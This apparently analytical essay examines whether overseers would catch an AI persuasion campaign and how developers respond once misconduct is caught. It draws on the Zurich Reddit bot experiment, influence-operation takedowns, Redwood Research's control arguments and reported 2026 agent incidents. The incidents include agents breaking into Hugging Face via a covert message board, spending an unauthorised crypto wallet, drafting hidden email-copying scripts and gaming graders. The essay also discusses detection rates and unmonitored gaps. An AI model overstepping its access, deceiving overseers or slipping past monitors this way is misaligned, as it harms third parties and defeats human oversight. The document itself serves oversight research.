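None of them was looking for a misaligned model. If one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations were about how much authority to give automated systems, Anthropic could rescore those 1,500 and probably detect a slant of about five points. To do this, it would need to know what a neutral score would be.

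### A slant without a plan

Finding a slant doesn't show that the model intended it. Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* reports on a study which found that the text companies use to train models contained more than ten times as many documents from Chinese state media as from Chinese Wikipedia. Models, including Claude and ChatGPT, gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, especially when people asked in Chinese. The training text could have produced this slant without the American companies or their models intending it.

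Safety measures can have a similar effect. *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, published by The Gold Report, describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude Sonnet 4 readily wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, attributes this partly to a feature meant to protect users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison. An overseer who only counted flyers would find a strong lean towards authoritarian rulers.

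A deliberate slant can also come from people rather than the model. In the Washington Post test, Grok gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers overall but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Elon Musk's public stance. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody intervened, though one topic is weak evidence.

Users' own wishes may also contribute to a slant. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people with distorted beliefs mostly sought agreement, got it, and built on it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers considered new models, a change in who was giving ratings, and users'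 growing willingness to confide in Claude, but couldn't settle on a cause. An overseer watching for a campaign would have seen a harmful pattern growing month by month and had the same difficulty explaining it.

User demand also complicates one of the more promising signs of intent, which is that an adviser favours automation only when the person asking has the authority to hand over control. Models change their answers to suit the person asking, and a model may assume that an official in charge of a savings programme wants to hear about automation. Overseers could separate the two explanations by comparing the answers given to officials who want more automation with those given to officials who distrust it. A model trying only to please should lean in opposite directions for the two groups, while a model running a campaign should push both towards automation, even if it pushed the sceptics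 more gently. Overseers would need about 650 independent answers for each group to detect a ten-point difference between them.

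## Who notices a persuasion campaign: the people addressed and the platforms

Overseers can learn of a slant without counting answers if someone who received a slanted answer tells them. A campaign that reaches a million people has a million people who could report it, so even a small chance that each of them speaks up could be enough. If two people in a thousand would report what the model told them, there is an 86% chance of at least one report by the time the model has spoken to a thousand people.

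But overseers hear from a witness only if she notices that an answer leans one way, blames the model rather than the evidence or the way she asked, and thinks it worth reporting. If 20% of people notice, a tenth of those blame the model and a tenth of those report it, then two people in a thousand report it, as assumed above. Halving each of the three figures gives one report per 4,000 people.

One report is also not enough to catch a campaign, because it concerns a single conversation that has an innocent explanation. Somebody has to receive many such reports, recognize that they are connected, and rule out the complaints that people make about honest models.

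### Requests and suggestions

The witness's task is much easier when the model makes a request. An employee who is asked to copy the model's weights can report the request without having to work out who is behind it.

The official who asks for a briefing on automated payments, by contrast, receives help she requested. She would have to know the literature to notice that the adviser left out a study, and she asked for the briefing because she doesn't know it. If she then pastes two paragraphs from the briefing into her own memo, she may come to regard the argument as hers.

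In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing for one side as they typed. People who wrote with the assistant leaned towards its side in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Most of them didn't notice that the suggestions were biased.

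Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. As before, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more effect than similar text they only read. Telling some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

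These results are worrying for the individual user but less decisive for the overseer, because a mass campaign would reach many of the minority who notice. The overseer needs to know how many of them would tell anyone. The experiments don't show this, because participants answered questions about the assistant at the end. Someone who agrees, when asked, that the suggestions were one-sided might never have raised the matter herself.

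The assistants were also fairly blatant, since they argued for one side throughout. The official's adviser gives accurate answers that lean slightly, so fewer people should notice. But the official sees four hundred answers, while participants in these experiments saw only one writing session's worth.

### Four months on r/changemyview

The best-documented test outside a laboratory of whether people notice a persuasion campaign is an experiment on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part. It took place on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its writer a "delta".

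Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted replies there, written by language models, from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished draft, describes the procedure. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last hundred contributions. In the third, a model trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the replies. The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it went up, usually within the hour.

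The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The draft reports higher rates: 18% with personal information, 17% without it and 9% for the specially trained model, compared with 3% for human users. The main reason is probably that the draft covers fewer cases. It starts from 1,061 posts and excludes those that were later deleted, which leaves 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the draft's rates average about 15%, or some 70 deltas. At that rate, all 1,783 comments would have earned about 260. Comments on posts that were later deleted therefore seem to have earned deltas far less often, and the comparison with human users is fair only if the team also excluded human comments on deleted posts.

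A delta is also easy to give. It acknowledges a good argument in a forum devoted to good arguments, and nobody knows how many of the 137 views stayed changed. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) recount in *How Far Did They Go?* that some critics asked how the team could be sure the people awarding deltas weren't bots themselves.

The accounts told many lies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* adds that some accounts invented whole families to strengthen an argument.

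This complicates the idea that a persuader who lies faces roughly the same risks as a saboteur. Someone can check a forged think-tank report by calling the think tank. These lies were just as deliberate, but readers had no way to check them, because a stranger's account of his own past names nobody they could contact, and demanding proof in a discussion of sexual violence would be cruel.

### Thirty-four accounts, or thirteen

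Reports differ on how many accounts the experiment used. Heise online says the team created 13, while Jaidka and Ahmed write of 34. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, explains the difference using the researchers' own statements. They launched 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so those accounts could still read and post but nobody else could see what they wrote. The other 13 stayed active. The forum's moderators also list 13 accounts in their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), and explain that they left out those Reddit had already removed.

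Jaidka and Ahmed analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, one account and about 250 comments fewer than the reported totals. They don't explain the gap.

Reddit therefore stopped 62% of the accounts within two weeks, which is a very high detection rate by the standards of the earlier arithmetic. If 34 planted flaws each had a 62% chance of being caught, and one catch ended the contest, a saboteur would have almost no chance of succeeding. The Zurich experiment went on for more than three months even though Reddit was catching accounts.

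Each ban stopped only one account. Automated filters may well have imposed the bans, which would be consistent with Reddit's statements. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Lee also wrote that neither the moderators nor Reddit had known about the work beforehand, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* interprets this to mean that Reddit learned of it only after it ended.

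Both statements can be true. A filter can flag an account as probably fake without anybody asking who made it, or whether they also made twenty others that appeared in the same forum within the same two weeks. In the terms used for planted code, these were 21 silent failures, because the team lost those accounts but Reddit learned nothing about the rest.

A filter may also respond to things that have little to do with deception. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI system that argued with viewers under YouTube videos about dieting and about the "manosphere", a set of online communities for men. Its account said that it was an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and the developers suspected that the links in them, or the admission itself, had set off the spam filter. If it was the admission, the filter was penalising an AI for disclosing itself, while r/changemyview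 had failed to notice undisclosed AI commenters. Some viewers argued with the system at length, but one replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left.

### Did anybody suspect?

The Zurich draft says that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. If so, none of the 1,783 comments raised an alarm, which puts an upper limit on the true alarm rate. If each comment independently has a probability a of raising an alarm, the probability that none does is (1 − a)^1783, which falls to 5% when a is about 0.17%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the alarm rate was below about one in 600 comments.

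Compared with the deltas, this looks very bad for the overseers. If one delta counted as a success and one alarm as a catch, the formula s/(s + c) would give the accounts at least a 98% chance of succeeding before they were caught.

The zero deserves some suspicion, though. The experimenters reported it in a draft that argues for the importance of their results, and they don't say how they looked for concerns. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the AI-written comments but not the replies, so their analysis doesn't confirm it.

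The forum's rules may also have kept people quiet. When the moderators announced what had happened, they explained that Rule 3 wouldn't stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. This suggests that the rule normally bars users from publicly accusing each other of being bots, so public silence is poor evidence of what readers thought. Users could have complained to the moderators privately, and the announcement doesn't rule out stray complaints about single accounts that nobody connected.

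The assumption of independence matters even more. Readers may react to an account and its history more than to any one comment, and only 13 accounts lasted more than two weeks. If those accounts were independent, zero alarms is compatible with up to 21% of such accounts arousing suspicion. If all the comments shared a style that this community couldn't recognise, the experiment amounts to a single trial, and one trial without an alarm is compatible with an alarm rate of up to 95%.

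Here is what those three readings give:

| What counts as one independent chance | Number without an alarm | 95% upper bound on the alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | 1,783 | 0.17% |
| An account that survived | 13 | 21% |
| The whole campaign | 1 | 95% |

The experiment shows that a campaign of this size can go unrecognised for four months, but it provides much less evidence about how often that would happen.

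Even at the low figure of 0.17%, a campaign of a million comments would raise about 1,700 alarms, which would be useful to an overseer if false alarms were rare. But people also accuse each other wrongly. According to Ho, the accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, in a forum that averaged 7,000. (Ho's wording could mean 10 to 15 for each account, but that would have come to more than 15,000 comments in four months.) At 15 comments a day and 0.17%, there would be one justified alarm about every 40 days. If one human comment in 2,000 drew a mistaken accusation, there would be about 140 false alarms in the same period. A moderator who looked into all of them would do a lot of work to reach a single bot, and might well decide it was human.

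Disclosure doesn't necessarily improve the ratio. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that trust came up repeatedly in the about 1,500 replies to the moderators' announcement. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still believe they weren't talking to bots. A reader commenting on the article put the share of bots on Reddit at about 95%. Somebody who believes this would have suspected all 13 accounts, along with nearly everybody else, so the moderators would have learned nothing from that suspicion.

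### What the comments had in common

The comments did share a recognisable pattern when Jaidka and Ahmed examined them together. They used a language model to label how each comment claimed authority and how it agreed or disagreed with the person addressed. About 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 93% openly disagreed with something. In earlier studies of what people write on the same forum, most counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The AI comments were also very similar in length, with half of them between 200 and 256 words.

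No single reader could see the whole campaign. The 1,532 archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the person whose opinion was under discussion normally saw only one. A 230-word reply that cites a study and mentions the writer's job is exactly what the forum's members want.

Someone who read an account's whole history had a better chance of noticing that it was an AI. Each of the 13 surviving accounts must have posted well over a hundred comments. If nearly all of an AI account's comments claim authority, and fewer than half of a person's do, one such comment has a likelihood ratio of about two in favor of AI. Ten in a row would have a combined ratio of about a thousand if the comments were independent, but they aren't, because some people cite sources every time they write. Checking for such runs would flag those people too, and they presumably far outnumber the Zurich accounts.

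The comparison is also weak because the human figures come from separate studies of other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say a comparison within the same threads is still needed. They also knew which accounts to study. But their results fit the pattern in the XZ Utils case, where the signs were in the public record and people could recognize them once they knew whom to look at.

The team revealed itself to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, as a disclosure step in its study plan, so nobody at Reddit or in the forum had to find it. The moderators complained to the university, waited for an answer, and told the forum's members on 26 April. During those 40 days, people who had awarded deltas to a machine still didn't know they had. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated. He had joined about a year earlier because he thought of the forum as a safe place to talk with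 other humans, so he had a strong reason to watch for machines, yet he had noticed nothing.

A misaligned model's campaign would be easier to notice than the experiment in some ways and harder in others. In the experiment, people chose the accounts and checked the comments. The accounts argued against whatever the poster believed, so they pushed no single conclusion, and a campaign that did would leave a more consistent trace. But the experiment took place in public, where anybody could read an account's history, while only the official reads her conversations with her adviser.

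### What exposes influence networks

Platforms and AI companies publish reports on the covert networks they remove. Governments or hired firms run most of these networks. People direct the campaigns, some using AI tools, but the reports provide a longer record of who notices than exists for campaigns run by AI.

Doppelganger, a Russian operation, copied the websites of European newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and filled the copies with false articles. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in September 2022 that it had removed the operation, which it said had begun that May. German journalists had already reported on part of it. The operation had about 1,600 Facebook accounts and 700 pages, but only about 4,000 accounts followed any of those pages. It came back many times, and in September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of its web addresses.

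Spamouflage, a Chinese network, has lasted longer still. The research company Graphika described it in 2019. In August 2023, Meta removed about 7,700 of the network's Facebook accounts and found it on more than 50 platforms. The network's pages had about 560,000 followers, but many seemed fake, and Meta saw little sign of a real audience. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that the network was using its models.

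Outsiders found both networks through signs such as copied websites and accounts that repeated each other, which a good argument doesn't need. Neither exposure began with a reader realising he had been misled. The same signs may also explain the networks' poor reach, since material that looks like spam is easy to ignore as well as easy to spot.

A case that Anthropic described in April 2025 is closer to slow persuasion. A firm that sold political influence to several clients used Claude to run more than a hundred fake personas on Facebook and X. It used the model to write their comments and to decide when each persona should comment, share or like a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, and according to Anthropic, the firm seemed to care more about keeping the campaign going than about attracting attention. Anthropic was better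 placed than readers to detect the campaign because the instructions for all the personas passed through its service, while each reader saw only what looked like one person with strong opinions.

Providers can also notice when a network returns. OpenAI banned the accounts of an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035 in August 2024 and reported on it again in June 2025. But each provider sees only how its own models are used. The Zurich team used models from three companies, including Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and run without Meta seeing the prompts.

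This record contains only the campaigns that somebody found, so it doesn't show that covert campaigns generally fail. If investigators found 90 of 100 clumsy networks but only five of 100 careful ones, readers of the published reports would naturally think that careful networks are rare. The Zurich experiment would also be missing from the record if the team had never written to the moderators.

### A maintainer who refused

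By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code, and that the maintainer had refused.

The tactic resembles that of the invented users who wore down Lasse Collin before the XZ Utils backdoor. This time the pressure led up to a specific request, which the recipient could refuse without deciding whether the people behind it were real. Maintainers routinely reject code because it is badly written or unnecessary. The readers on r/changemyview had no such request to refuse, because the accounts only asked them to reconsider their views.

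The refusal protected the software, but by itself it would have been another silent failure, because the agent could take the same code to another project under other names. For it to count as a catch, somebody has to find out that the identities were false and that one agent was behind them, which is much easier for whoever holds the agent's records than for the person reading its messages. The maintainer also had a bad request to recognise, whereas the official with the slanted adviser may never receive one.

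## What happens after a catch

Refusing an AI agent's code, as the maintainer did, protects one project. A catch can protect other projects too, but only if someone with the authority to act hears of it, believes it and responds in a way that lowers the risk from later attempts.

Weak links make good monitoring less useful. The model that succeeds on 0.5% of its attempts while overseers catch 5% wins 9% of contests if the first catch ends them. If each of the first three links holds 80% of the time, only 51% of catches lead to action. The rest have the same effect as silent failures, so the model wins 16% of contests. If each of the three links holds half the time, it wins 44%.

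These figures apply to a developer whose chance of acting on a catch doesn't depend on whether it acted on earlier ones. But a developer that ignores one catch because it is in a hurry will probably ignore the next one too. If there is a 51% chance that the developer always acts on catches and a 49% chance that it never does, the model wins about 54% of contests, even though the average response rate is still 51%.

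### Stopping the model or learning from it

A developer that catches its model can stop using it, or keep using it and learn from the caught case how to make later attempts harder. Redwood Research wants developers to commit in advance to stopping. That promise may be harder to keep than it sounds, because the developer may have to act quickly and many people with a stake in the model will oppose switching it off. Customers, for example, tend to want contracts that penalise the developer whenever the model is unavailable. The developer could add an exception for shutdowns prompted by evidence of an escape attempt.

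A developer may deploy a model while planning to shut it down if it is caught scheming. The developer may think scheming is unlikely, or its staff may have disagreed about the risk and settled on this plan as a compromise. Redwood Research adds that a clear catch could make strong laws or international cooperation more likely.

A developer that keeps using a model after catching it scheming can check which safeguards worked, train its monitors to recognise similar acts, and search the model's past conduct for attempts it missed. Redwood Research still calls this a really scary position. It thinks the law would ideally forbid developers from deploying a model they know to be scheming, at least without outside permission.

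It still gives an example in which the developer's estimate of the risk falls after a catch. The developer starts with a 25% chance that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would eventually escape, so the overall risk is 2.5%. After the catch, the developer is certain that the model is scheming. But the attempt was far from succeeding, and the developer has used it to improve the safeguards, so the chance of escape falls to 2%, which is now also the overall risk.

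The result depends on that last link. If the chance of escape fell only from 10% to 5%, the estimated risk would double from 2.5% to 5%. To reduce the risk, the developer would have to cut the chance of escape by more than three quarters. The developer could also wrongly believe it had done so, because a model might stage a few feeble attempts to make its overseers complacent. Redwood Research doubts that this would help the model if the developer allowed for the possibility.

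### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and they were looking for a way to pass the test.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had built another one.

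Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The next day, about eight weeks after the first sighting, its investigators connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Once OpenAI investigated, it readily believed what it found because the agents had written down their reasoning. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Overseers of the official's adviser might also be able to read its reasoning, but a slant that comes from training may not show up in it.

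OpenAI's response combined Redwood Research's two options. It locked away the research model's weights but kept developing and using other models under tighter controls, even though agents running on one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. In OpenAI's defence, the agents had been running without the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, which it found can make a model over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

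OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when it published its account of the breach.

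Responding was expensive, which makes the third link less reliable. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### Pausing before anyone is sure

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff also have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert from its monitors is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if the evidence is still uncertain.

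Overseers need much less confidence to interrupt a model for an afternoon than to accuse it of sabotage, which partly solves a problem with the definition of a catch. Suppose a pause loses one unit of value and the harm it might prevent would lose a hundred. The pause is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If withdrawing the model for good loses fifty units, that chance has to be above 50%.

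A department that is 11% sure its adviser is misaligned could therefore reasonably ask a second adviser to check important briefings, even though it has no grounds for removing the first. But the rule depends on an alert, and a single slanted briefing is unlikely to trigger one.

It is also hard to say how much earlier the new monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI believes it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so this estimate has the same weakness as Nealon's search for Jia Tan. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it before the breach, and in May nobody at OpenAI acted on what its staff had seen.

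### What OpenAI found in its old records

The investigation led OpenAI to look for other incidents, much as Redwood Research recommends after a catch. In September, OpenAI published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, there were 19 reports. Most of these incidents had taken place in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

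In one case from June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to finish a task. Both models questioned in writing whether they should be doing this. These are the dates of some of the year's incidents:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it |
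|---|---|---|---|
| Download of hospital data | June | Months later | October |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Research model reaches the internet | September | September | Late September |
| Automated grader tries to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

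The table would show shorter delays for more recent incidents even if OpenAI's monitoring had stayed the same, because a list published in mid-October can't yet include an incident from early October that takes five months to find. Incident counts are just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI cuts the number of incidents from 100 to 50 while raising the share it finds from 10% to 50%, the number it reports rises from 10 to 25.

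Missed incidents can also make later ones more likely. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the model and so trains it to cheat again. OpenAI found complex cheating becoming more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and thinks this may have contributed to the breach. In the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of success stays the same until a catch, but the real chance can rise if training rewards the model for unnoticed misconduct.

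The same problem can arise with persuasion. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave higher ratings to some of the answers most likely to mislead them, so a developer that trains on users' ratings could strengthen a slant without knowing it was there.

### Misaligned aims, overreach and misconfiguration

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned. OpenAI attributes their conduct mainly to cheating, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, and readily adopting each other's goals. Some stopped working on their own task and gathered access and passwords for the group. This is worrying, but it isn't evidence of a long-term plan to gain power, and the argument that an attacker must escape detection every time is mostly about AIs with such a plan.

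Copies of the same model also behaved differently. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data. Their refusal doesn't clear them of suspicion, since they had the same weights as the attackers, but it could have reassured overseers who happened to question an agent that refused.

The cryptocurrency payment looks more like overreach. The model was trying to finish its assigned task and used something it had no right to use. OpenAI describes a milder case, in which a model that was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, also published them. Overreach can do serious damage, but a model that oversteps to be useful has no particular reason to hide a success from the people who asked for it.

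Misconfigured tests call for a different response. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, some of them as early as April. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and mistakenly put a real company within its reach, the model can harm that company even though its aims may be exactly what they asked for. In that case the testers should fix the test, since retraining the model might achieve nothing.

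Sometimes the developer doesn't know which kind of case it has. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as suspecting, without being certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions. The scripts would have looked very much like the work of a spy to someone outside the company who found them on a planted machine.

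### The September pause

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The configuration error explains only part of the incident, because the model still had to use it.

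OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* attributes the pause to security concerns and gives its length as 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* connects the pause with a growing number of reports about out-of-control agents, including some that had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. Both may have contributed to the pause.

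On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October. Shelving a model is closer to Redwood Research's first option than pausing training is, because OpenAI gives up the model's revenue as well as some time.

The response went better than in May. Staff noticed the September incident, took it seriously and stopped work within days. It is less clear whether the response lowered the risk. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI then closed. OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. But on 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let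 hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

The October incident in the table happened five days after training resumed. The automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports was a model OpenAI used to check other models, so it was one of the links.

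### Catches that stay inside the company

A developer can also catch its model and tell nobody outside. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. MacDonald (2026) notes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. The new disclosure framework appeared less than two weeks later. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its public page had listed only 19 cases a week earlier, though one incident can affect several organisations.

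On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that he alleges at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI company faces the same problem. No court has tested the allegations.

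OpenAI has begun to let outside researchers see some of its internal systems. One group, Apollo Research, will look for signs of sabotage by models. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Even with these limits, the access should make it harder for a catch to remain unknown outside the company, at least for the agreed models.

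### Could an early catch make things worse?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI control may increase the risk of catastrophe for this reason. He expects AI failures of all sizes. Control prevents many of the small and moderately large ones, which would otherwise frighten the public and move governments to act. He points out that aviation became safe through rules that states adopted after people had died. If developers catch their models quietly, society may get no such warning before a failure too large to survive.

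A defender of control replied that looking for misconduct should normally produce more evidence of danger than not looking. He asked which failures would be visible enough to provoke a strong response but carry little risk of catastrophe. A weak model might escape and do obvious damage with almost no chance of taking over, but he thought this unlikely. A model seeking power would do better to sabotage research quietly or win people over, and if its developer doesn't catch it doing so, probably nobody else will.

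Kulveit answered that it matters who catches the model. He doubted that an AI company would shut down its own model after catching it sabotaging something. He also thought that gaining power invisibly is much harder than gaining it visibly, so even fairly clever models would make mistakes in public. Another commenter expected society to respond only once large numbers of people lost their jobs, which would make earlier warnings matter less.

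Control can make regulation less likely by preventing small public failures, and its direct benefit has to outweigh that loss. As a rough illustration, suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and strong regulation would halve it. Without control there are ten small public failures, each with a 10% chance of leading to regulation. The chance of regulation is then 65%, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 6.7%. If control prevents eight of the ten failures, the chance of regulation drops to 19%, and the risk is 9.05% before counting any direct benefit of control. That direct benefit would have to cut the remaining risk by about a quarter for control to break even.

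Suppose the developer publishes the eight catches, and each is half as likely as a public failure to lead to regulation. Control then has to remove about an eighth of the risk to break even. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how publishing catches can lead to some of the regulation that Kulveit expects accidents to cause.

The events at OpenAI support him in part. What its staff saw in May led to no general response, while a public break-in at Hugging Face was followed by a training pause, a search of old records, outside reviewers and a lawsuit. Better monitoring in early July might have prevented most of that. But OpenAI paused again in September over an incident it had contained, and it found the June incidents by looking for them. The public failure seems to have made the company take its later catches more seriously.

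Kulveit's argument is much weaker when applied to persuasion. A planted flaw may eventually cause a breach that everyone can see. But if the official's adviser succeeds, the official signs an order she believes in and nothing goes wrong in public, so there is no useful accident for an early catch to prevent. Kulveit's point about the overseers is more troubling. He expects people at AI companies to talk at length with their own models about alignment, and to trust them. The defender of control thought developers could test whether a model was leading their staff astray. Kulveit doubted this would be easy, and the difficulty of measuring a slant suggests he is right.

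### Beliefs that outlast a correction

After the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered, the project published clean versions, and installing one removed the backdoor. No similar fix exists for the official, because she keeps the opinions she formed across four hundred answers even if her department switches off the adviser.

Psychologists call part of this problem the continued influence effect. In an experiment published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less if the messages offered another cause, such as arson, which suggests that people hold on to a retracted explanation when they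 have nothing to replace it with.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky later combined 32 studies of this kind, with 6,527 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections didn't completely remove the effect of the misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant (p = .045). So corrections usually remove most of the misinformation's effect, and people can change their minds back.

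Corrections may work less well than average in the official's case, though. Walter and Tukachinsky found that they were less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction. Her adviser was usually right, it leaned the same way all year, and nobody corrected it until the end. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source, but a department that has just caught its adviser misleading people can hardly ask it to issue the correction.

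These studies also corrected definite false statements. Everything the adviser told the official was accurate, so there is nothing to retract. Somebody would have to show her the studies the adviser left out and explain why they matter. She might then reconsider, but she can't list the opinions she holds only because of the adviser. The most practical remedy is probably to review the orders she signed, since her department can reverse those whether or not she changes her mind.

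### When people want the model back

The official also has some say in what happens to the adviser. If her colleagues propose withdrawing it, she may tell them that it has served her well for a year, and as far as she knows that is true. A persuasion campaign differs in this way from a flaw in a server's login routine, because the people who have to believe the catch is real and act on it may include those the model has already persuaded.

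The nearest real case did not involve a catch. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. People again protested and signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

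None of this is evidence that GPT-4o planned to win defenders. It was warm and agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made it too flattering. Training a model to please people is enough to explain why some of them became attached to it. Others preferred its writing or had built their work around it.

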